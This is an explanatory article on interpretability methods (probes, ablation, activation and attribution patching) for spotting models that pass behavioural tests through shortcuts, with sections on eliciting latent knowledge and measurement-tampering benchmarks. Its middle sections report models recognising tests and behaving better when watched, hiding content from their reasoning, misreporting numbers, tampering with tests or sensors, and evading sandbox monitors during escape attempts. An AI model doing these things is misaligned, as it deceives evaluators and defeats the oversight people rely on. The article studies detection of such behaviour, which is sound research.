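# Using interpretability signals to catch what input-output testing misses

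## Why models that pass the same tests can differ inside

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the computation inside trained neural networks. Most evaluations of AI systems use input-output testing, also called behavioural or black-box testing, in which a tester gives the model chosen inputs and judges it only by its answers or actions, without examining that computation. An interpretability signal, or white-box evidence, is any measurement of a network's internal computation used as evidence about how it reached an output. Some safety researchers hope these signals can catch models whose answers look fine but come from a shortcut, a guess about what the grader wants to see, or an unintended aim.

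Suppose a classifier must sort short professional biographies into nurses and professors, and every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor a man. A classifier that has learned to recognise the profession gets every example right, and so does one that has learned to recognise only gender. The two would give different answers for male nurses and female professors, who do not appear in the data.

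| Biography | In the data? | Classifier using profession | Classifier using gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Professor |
| Female professor | No | Professor | Nurse |

This can happen with real models. When the interpretability researcher Sam Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies like these, it mostly learned to detect gender.

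Let C₁ and C₂ be the two classifiers, and let Dₐ be the ambiguous data, the examples on which the intended rule and the improper rule give the same answer. C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on Dₐ if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in Dₐ. Over the full range of the task, which includes male nurses and female professors, the classifiers differ and one is more accurate. In 2024 Marks posed the problem of identifying which classifier works as intended. The investigator has both classifiers, a description of the task in ordinary language and samples from Dₐ, and may look at the classifiers' internals, but has no labelled examples on which they disagree. A few correctly labelled examples of male nurses would make the problem trivial.

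In the hard version of the problem, the investigator has no task inputs from outside Dₐ, so no biographies of male nurses, labelled or unlabelled. In the relaxed version, the investigator can read those biographies and see that the classifiers label them differently, but isn't given the correct labels. That is hardly an obstacle for nurses, because anyone can read a biography and label it, but it is one when the investigator can't find out the right answer. For example, one model might predict whether a diamond is still in a vault, and another whether the vault's camera will show a diamond. Their predictions match as long as the camera works. The investigator may have plenty of records from nights when a thief could have tampered with the camera, but no way to find out whether the diamond was still in the vault.

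In practice, the two versions overlap a little, because both allow general text unrelated to the task. Many interpretability tools are trained on such text, which is bound to contain some male nurses. This probably makes little difference in the nurse case, because a part of the network that responds to female pronouns also does so visibly on the ambiguous data. It might matter more with subtler shortcuts.

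Marks uses the term "cognition-based oversight" for judging a model by whether it performs the intended computation. Most other schemes for supervising capable models get the models to produce different outputs and then help a human decide which is better, for instance by having models debate each other or by checking an answer step by step. These schemes cannot work if we assume the models' outputs are identical. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and real models seldom agree on everything, but it isolates what internal evidence can add.

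### Same answers, different computation

More input-output testing does not help to distinguish two models that respond alike to every available input. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses, C₁ and C₂, by a likelihood ratio, P(observation | C₁) / P(observation | C₂). When the models respond alike, this ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) works this out for two tiny systems, a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another and a chain in which the signal runs along a single path. Their input-output statistics are identical at the delay with which they respond, so input-output data give no evidence about which system is present, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, a factor of roughly 1.2 per trial, and recording all four units does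 so in about four trials. Some internal recordings also fail to distinguish mechanisms, and the paper describes different mechanisms that produce identical data in every recording of a single step.

Larger networks can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix G, the weights GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ give exactly the same y, but the values in the hidden layer change from W₁x to GW₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) follows a random walk through such solutions, in which the weights change continuously while the output stays the same. The resulting networks differ in how easily a simple decoder can read information from the hidden layer and in how sensitive they are to noise.

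Equal test scores are even weaker evidence than identical answers that two models are alike inside. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks with different training histories went through the same 10,000 further training updates. They ended with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5% but disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, and a score for the lasting difference in their internal representations stayed clearly above zero.

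Networks can even agree on every input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire behaviour. One network draws a skull and has the skull's left-right symmetry built into its internals. A network that learns the same skull by conventional gradient descent usually ends up with separate, tangled pathways for the two sides. Perturbing the weights reveals the difference. The paper calls good outputs from such tangled internals "imposter intelligence".

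Most internal differences are harmless, including the matrix G. A difference matters for oversight if it affects whether the output depends on an improper feature, meaning one it should not depend on given the task's purpose.

### How tests miss the difference

Input-output tests can miss improper reliance when the test data do not separate the intended rule from the improper one, when the graders cannot judge the output, or when the model recognises the test.

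The classic case of test data that fail to distinguish between the rules models use comes from image classification. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions, and failed when he could not see them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers, a deep neural network and one that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horse, car and train.

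The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score f(x) backwards through the model and divides it among the input pixels, so that the pixels' relevance scores add up to f(x). On a heatmap, the neural network's scores lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to Flickr, where horse photographs very often bore a copyright watermark. The benchmark's makers had collected the images from Flickr automatically, and the challenge's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for years.

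Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Both of those checks are input-output tests that anyone could have run without a heatmap, but nobody had a reason to paste copyright tags onto cars until the heatmap drew attention to the corner. The researchers used this internal evidence to choose which test to run. The neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps automatically, they found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye.

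A test can also include the revealing case and still fail because the grader misjudges it. If a camera feed shows a diamond, the grader gives full marks whether or not the diamond is there. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, and peralice, skimming them, at first took these marks for grader bugs. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and revised it several times against examples that staff had found by hand, but it still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

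Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the problem worse because the test itself changes the model's behaviour. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this by writing the model's behaviour as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and a further signal, z. The model counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a z that carries any information about the testing regime, such as a habitual turn of phrase in test prompts. If z reveals every test, a model that behaves well whenever z suggests a test will produce the same distribution over everything the evaluator can record as a model that always behaves well. A perfect score therefore can't distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation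 and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This proves that such models can exist, but doesn't show how common they are. The paper's theorem also rests on assumptions about what the model can express and what the evaluator can observe.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.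 Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. peralice examined this in a small experiment that took a couple of days, and calls the results tentative. In one environment built to tempt models into a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so a tester who announced the test would have seen a far more honest model. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

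Reading the reasoning that models write before they answer may not solve this problem, because that reasoning is also an output, and AISI found it becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working; for models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Monitors that see only actions have also become less effective. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused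 to try, and AISI had switched off the safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

A model can be aware that it is being evaluated without mentioning it in the text it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness visible only in its internals. Anthropic has begun to measure the latter.

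### What there is to look at

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a word in a biography. In a language model, the list can contain thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning.

A feature is a property of the input or situation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. In the nurse case, one feature might be "the subject is a woman" and another might be "the text mentions hospital work."

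A researcher can test whether a layer holds some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. To probe for gender, the researcher collects activations from biographies of men and women and fits a simple rule to tell them apart. If the rule works on new biographies, the layer contains information about gender, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. If both nurse classifiers were built on top of the same language model, a gender probe on that model would give the same result for each. The researcher also has to know what to look for before training a probe.

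A sparse autoencoder learns from many unlabeled activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few features, which are directions drawn from a large set. The researcher then names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This method suits a search for shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the names are educated guesses.

Ablation tests whether an internal component causally affects a model's output. The researcher switches the component off, or replaces it with its average value, and observes how the output changes. Switching off the gender features should make the gender classifier's accuracy collapse but barely affect the profession classifier. The two would then give different answers on the data where they used to agree, so the researcher could tell them apart without any examples of male nurses.

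Looking inside a model does not guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks that compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It found many different sub-networks that each computed the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what any given sub-network computed. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants a complete explanation of a model. Telling the nurse classifiers apart requires knowing only whether the answer depends on gender, although rival explanations could disagree about that too.

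### The proposal and its two questions

The proposal is to take models that pass the available tests, measure which features and internal paths their outputs depend on, and use the results to decide which model to trust, repair or hold back. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse.

A developer who suspects a model of scheming, or hiding its real aims, risks two serious errors: deploying a model that is scheming, or being unable to deploy one that isn't. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes both in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* and doubts that attempts to provoke bad behaviour will settle the matter. The group's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour, but would accept a malign-looking internal reading if it also predicted what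 the model does. The evidence that the model relied on the copyright tag meets that standard, since the heatmap correctly predicted what would happen to the Ferrari. Investigators have far fewer chances to make such a check when a model misbehaves only if it detects no sign of a test.

Correctly identifying a problem from interpretability signals does not guarantee that acting on them will produce good behaviour. A developer might remove a classifier's gender features and find that it now relies on first names. Training a model until the signal disappears could remove the unwanted reliance, or could only move it to where the signal no longer detects it.

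## Deciding which internal dependence is improper

Someone has to state what a model's output may depend on before an interpretability signal can count for or against the model. Suppose a measurement shows that a classifier's output depends heavily on a feature for gender. This is a fault if the classifier is supposed to sort biographies by profession, but not if it is supposed to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" at the top of a letter. Neither the measurement nor anything else inside the network determines which task was intended.

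The statistical idea of a spurious correlation doesn't settle which dependences are improper either. Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable and could still be useful. It may be fine for a model to predict night-time brightness from tide tables, but the same model would mislead an engineer who wanted to know how damming an estuary would affect the light.

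### Gender, and the paths by which it acts

Gender is an easy case. The task "identify the profession" rules it out as a basis for the answer, and an investigator who sees a feature respond to "she" and "her" knows roughly what the feature represents. Even so, "the output must not depend on gender" is a poor specification. Most nurses are women, so in a realistic sample women's biographies mention nursing degrees more often than men's do. A classifier that reads only the degrees will correctly label more women than men as nurses. Gender can properly affect the output through qualifications, but not through the pronouns and first names that the faulty classifier uses.

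Researchers who study discrimination have also faced this problem. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Peter Bickel and colleagues examined applications to the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

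Later work on path-specific fairness put the distinction in causal terms. The total effect of an attribute is the change in the output when the attribute changes and everything downstream responds. A path-specific effect is the change in the output when the attribute's new value acts only along chosen paths, while every other path carries the old value. Let G be gender, D the department and S the score that a model gives an applicant, and let D(g) be the value that D takes when G = g. For a change from g to g′:

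- total effect = S(g′, D(g′)) − S(g, D(g))
- direct effect = S(g′, D(g)) − S(g, D(g))

The direct effect is the path-specific effect for the path that runs straight from gender to the score. Now suppose that gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and that "department" is a number that is higher for departments that admit more readily:

- department = 0.4 × gender
- score = a × gender + 0.5 × department

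Substituting the first line into the second gives score = (a + 0.2) × gender. The total effect is 0.2 when a = 0, none of it direct, and 0.4 when a = 0.2, half of it direct. An auditor who measured only the total effect could not tell the model with a = 0.2 from one that ignored gender but gave department twice the weight.

The total effect can also hide a forbidden effect completely. With a = −0.2, men and women get the same average score, because the model directly lowers men's scores by exactly as much as their choice of department raises them. The effects of the two paths add up to the total in this linear example, but they may not in a neural network, where the effect of one path can depend on the values passing through another.

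In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser treat discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along particular causal paths, which the analyst has to choose. For example, an applicant's sex can affect university admission through the department they apply to. A university might accept that path as fair if applicants choose freely, and reject it if schools steer girls away from engineering. The verdict would differ even if the computed effects were the same.

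### Whether "the diamond is safe" depends on the cameras

The vault example from the previous section is harder. A model that judges whether a diamond is safe may have little evidence besides camera footage, so a rule against any dependence on the cameras would forbid too much. Let R be what is really in the vault and V what the cameras will show. The verdict is improper if it follows V instead of R. A better specification lets the model use footage as evidence about R, but requires that the verdict not change when V changes and R stays fixed. Even a model that works as intended might represent the cameras in some detail, because a cut cable makes theft more likely.

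Measurement tampering happens when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. For example, a coding model that trains on unit tests might alter the tests so that they pass. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why this might become common. If corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers who select actions based on predicted measurements may inadvertently build systems that corrupt the sensors.

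Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned this into a test for detection methods in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets in which each example has a text input, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted set, all the measurements match the true answer. The untrusted set also includes some examples, which the researchers call fake positives, where all the measurements are positive but the true answer is no. A detection method gets the inputs and measurements from both sets but no true answers for the untrusted set, so this is the relaxed version of Marks's problem.

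In the diamond dataset, each input is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list, the vault, that initially contains a diamond. The program then measures the greatest shine and greatest hardness in the vault and checks whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. Each of the dataset's eight variants has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted examples are fake positives.

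Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict the measurements. They hoped that predicting well would require computing whether the diamond was still there, so that the activations would contain this information. But the activations also contain the predicted measurements, and a probe trained on the trusted set could learn to detect either one.

Their most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on tampering attempts that only partly succeed. If the shine and hardness readings indicate a diamond but the description doesn't, something has interfered. The researchers trained a probe to separate these inconsistent examples from the trusted set, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. In effect, the inconsistent examples define the improper feature, so nobody has to describe it in words.

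Another method removes the forbidden information from the activations. Let n be the unit vector that points from the average activation for untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement to the average for those with all measurements positive. Replacing each activation z with z − ⟨z, n⟩n removes what a linear probe could use to tell whether all the measurements are positive. A new probe, trained on the trusted set, must then use something else that predicts the answer, possibly the presence of the diamond. A third approach, "dirtiness" probing, separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives differ more from the trusted ones than real positives do.

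Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. As a ceiling, the researchers used models trained on the true answers.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result without true answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
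| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | All three probing methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in an edited version | The tampering probe beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling |
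| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | Results of test cases | No method clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results as close to the ceiling in one summary and not close in another. It is clearer that the methods did worst on datasets where a failed attempt leaves no strong evidence of tampering. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 and fail others. These mixed results occur without any interference, so they are not a sign of tampering.

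In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran part of the benchmark. Their tampering probe scored 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in 2023. They suspect that small differences in how the measurement predictor was trained explain the gap, and caution against comparing the figures directly. The tampering probe still did best on both datasets.

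The paper's own method, ACE, trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted set and to disagree confidently on some of the untrusted examples. It came within a percentage point of the probe on the diamond dataset, without using any measurements from the untrusted set. It still needs a rule for deciding which classifier is the intended one, and on the diamond dataset that rule comes from how the benchmark is built. Nobody in these programs tampers while the diamond is safe, so wherever the two classifiers disagree, the intended one is the one that answers "no". The biographies have no such rule, because a classifier that uses gender can be wrong in either direction.

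These results come from small models (at most 7 billion parameters in the 2023 work) and from tampering that the researchers wrote into the data, with no model trying to evade the probe.

### Telling "true" from "what smart people believe"

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world, including facts that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A predictor uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

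To find out, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares most of the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues illustrate them by supposing that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and expresses its location in the human's terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the footage and the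 actions would conclude.

If the diamond is gone but the camera still convincingly shows it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is missing and the human simulator answers that it is safe. On the training cases, where people judge correctly, the two give identical answers and so have the same loss, the error that training tries to reduce. If people mislabel a case, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

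The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with the same predicted footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator, meaning a reporter that answers as a person watching the footage would, has to give the same answer in both. This suggests testing for human simulation, without labels, by varying the predictor's internal representation of the vault while holding the footage fixed and checking whether the answer changes. A reporter whose answer changes isn't a pure human simulator, but it could still be responding to an irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

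Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a variable latent if the developers can't observe it directly. For example, an AI may be able to make out the shapes of objects around a drone from the points its laser scanner records, while a person given the same points can't. The training reward can't depend directly on a latent variable. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that evaluators would mark as true. The theorem does not show how often honest agents would emerge in practice, and it does not cover strategies that use internal evidence.

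Some evidence suggests that activations can help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes could often recover the right answers from models fine-tuned to make systematic errors. A probe could also have picked up the answer that the model was about to give. The researchers could tell the two answers apart because they knew which were right, but nobody knows this in the hard cases of ELK.

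### The worry that the difficulty only moves

Marks expects the method that worked for gender to fail on this last problem. An investigator could list the features that a classifier relies on, but would have to interpret them from the inputs that activate them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart people" would activate on the same statements wherever people can check the answer. The investigator would therefore find the two features as hard to tell apart as the two classifiers were from their behaviour.

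The gender case shows that this doesn't always happen. The classifier's features are more specific than its answers, and some activate only on female pronouns. It would be odd to interpret such a feature as "female pronoun that refers to a nurse".

Marks suggests two ways forward. One is to interpret a feature by its role in the network, including which other features it interacts with. A feature for what smart people believe might draw on information about what people have seen or studied, which a feature for truth would not need. This could expose some forbidden paths even in ELK. For example, a feature for how clever the questioner is may properly affect the wording of an answer, but an effect on whether the model calls a statement true would be a warning sign.

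He also suggests looking for settings where the improper feature is easy to recognise, and his best example so far is measurement tampering. A classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to represent the cameras on every input, while the intended classifier often doesn't need to. Redwood's *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* adds that failed tampering can leave evidence, and that measurements may agree for a different reason when someone has faked them. General ELK has neither advantage. In models trained on human writing, "what humans think" may well be more prominent than "what is true", so a search for the most prominent truth-like feature could find the wrong one.

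The value of this reply depends on how many important tasks resemble the vault. Roger and colleagues argue that many do. For example, an AI that runs a power plant might fake the plant's output by hacking the electricity meters, and its developers could add more meters. But they accept that even perfect detection would not catch an AI that avoided doing good alignment research if people could not judge the work until the whole problem was solved. A reviewer who commented on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's post about the work, is more doubtful and thinks robust, redundant measurements are impossible for most of the important tasks. The reviewer was also disappointed that so few researchers had used the benchmark.

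Some of the original difficulty remains even in the favourable cases. Redwood's researchers have not found a precise definition of measurement tampering that determines whether a given dataset has the structure they rely on. They also note that if an outsider attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, there may be signs of tampering even though the diamond is safe. Marks's reply therefore seems right for tasks with several good measurements and a recognisable way to fake them, but it does not solve the general problem.

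### Writing the specification

It is best to write the specification before looking at the model's features, because afterwards it is easy to find a plausible excuse for almost any feature.

1. State what the output should track in the world. For the vault, this is whether the diamond is there, whatever the footage shows.
2. List the other rules that would give the same answers on the available data, such as "the camera will show a diamond" or "a guard would think the diamond is safe".
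3. For each of these rules, trace the paths by which its central attribute could reach the output, and mark each path as permitted or forbidden, with a reason. If people disagree about a path, as they might about the choice of department, record who decides.
4. Describe how an investigator would recognise the attribute inside the model and distinguish it from its closest permitted neighbour. If nobody can do this, one fallback is to flag outputs that come from unusual internal processing, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes.
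5. Decide how large an effect along a forbidden path would matter, and predict the mistakes it would cause. For the profession classifier, the prediction is that it will label male nurses as professors.

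## Measuring which internal paths an output depends on

A rule that an output must not depend on gender is useful only if someone can measure the dependence. A probe cannot measure it, because a network may hold information it never uses. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer gives the same result however far the activation moves along v. If the activations for women lay further along v than those for men, a probe could read gender from h perfectly, yet nothing the network computes from Wh would depend on that difference. To find out whether the network uses the information, an investigator has to change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

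### Ablation and patching

The simplest way to test whether an output depends on a component is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Testing one component on one input takes one run of the model, or forward pass, so testing 1,000 components on 100 biographies takes 100,000 passes.

Ablation removes everything that a component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. If ablating a component makes the answer wrong, the loss of any of this information could be the reason. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with its value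 on another input. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on the second input and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the first input, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
4. Record how the output changes, then repeat for the other components.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an indirect effect:

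IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here m is a number calculated from the output, a is the activation under test, and a_patch is its value on the second input. The "do" means the experimenter sets the activation's value directly. For example, x_clean might be "The teacher", the second input "The teachers", and m the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If patching a neuron raises m a lot, the neuron strongly influences whether the model picks a singular or plural verb.

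In the hard version of Marks's problem, an investigator studying the profession classifier has to use ablation or patch between examples already in the data. The obvious pair for patching, a female nurse's biography and the same text with male pronouns, is unavailable because the edited text is a male nurse's biography, which this version rules out.

### Why ablating one thing at a time can miss a dependence

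Suppose the classifier computes its score for "nurse" from two internal features: g, for "the subject is a woman", and p, for "the text describes nursing". For a female nurse, both equal 1.

| Change to the female nurse's run | score = 2g + p | score = max(g, p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Set g to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set p to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, ablating each feature alone lowers the score by that feature's weight, 2 for one and 1 for the other. With the maximum, ablating either feature alone changes nothing, although the output depends on both. The classifier that uses the maximum calls a female professor a nurse, because g = 1 and p = 0 give a score of 1, but an investigator who saw only the single ablations might conclude that it ignores gender.

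Patching in the other direction exposes the problem. A male professor has g = p = 0 and a score of 0, but patching in g = 1 from a female nurse's run raises the score to 1. This works even in the hard version, because the data contains both biographies.

The maximum behaves like an OR gate, where either input is enough. With an AND gate, such as min(g, p), the pattern reverses. Removing either feature from the female nurse lowers the score to 0, while adding just one to the male professor does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that removing a component's normal value tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, and restoring that value tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other, so both tests are worth running.

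Ablating g and p together would also reveal the dependence, but only if the investigator knew which components to pair. A set of 1,000 components contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

Language models have backup components that can compensate when another component is ablated. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, answers "Mary". Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, copy the name into the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a whole attention layer was ablated, another increased its effect. Compensation is usually partial. In that work, it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which leaves a smaller but often still visible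 drop.

An investigator can look for backup components by comparing a component's direct contribution to the output with the drop caused by ablating it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct answer. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The same comparison would be useful when a forbidden feature seems to have little effect.

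### Following a single path

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, so the result combines effects through permitted and forbidden paths. Path patching sends the new value to only one receiving component and the old value to the rest of the network. It measures the same kind of path-specific effect as in the admissions example.

Suppose component A affects the output C, and B lies between them. A might act on C only through B, or it might act on C directly while B uses A's output to adjust the strength of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, while path patching distinguishes them because only the second has a direct connection from A to C. They suggest starting with large components and patching individual paths last. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of components. If each of 1,000 components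 can feed every later one, there are 499,500 direct connections to test.

### Cheaper estimates from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects without performing each patch. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes as the activation changes, and assumes that this rate stays constant:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once.

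The gradient-based estimate is exact for 2g + p but can be wrong for max(g, p), even when g and p differ. If g = 2 and p = 1, the gradient with respect to g is 1, so the estimated effect of setting g to 0 is −2. The true effect is −1, because the maximum is p once g falls below 1.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at N points between the two activations:

IE ≈ (average of ∇ₐm along the path) · (a_patch − a_clean)

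As g falls from 2 to 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the estimate is −1, which is correct. However, when g = p = 1, integrated gradients correctly give an estimate of 0 for ablating g alone, so they miss the dependence, as ablation does.

| Method | Approximate cost for n inputs and k components |
| --- | --- |
| Ablation or activation patching | nk forward passes |
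| Path patching | Up to nk²/2 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | 2n forward and n backward passes |
| Integrated gradients with N steps | Rises with N and with the number of components that must be handled in sequence |

Attribution patching can produce large errors in real networks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared its estimates with the results of actual patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An investigator who selected the top 20 heads by estimated effect for closer study would have missed it.

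Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, the leading error term is ½δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, flagging components with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

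Adding the missing term usually improves the estimate. It lifted the GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th, but on one Pythia-410M task it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought that error down to 18%. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that produced the copyright-tag heatmaps.

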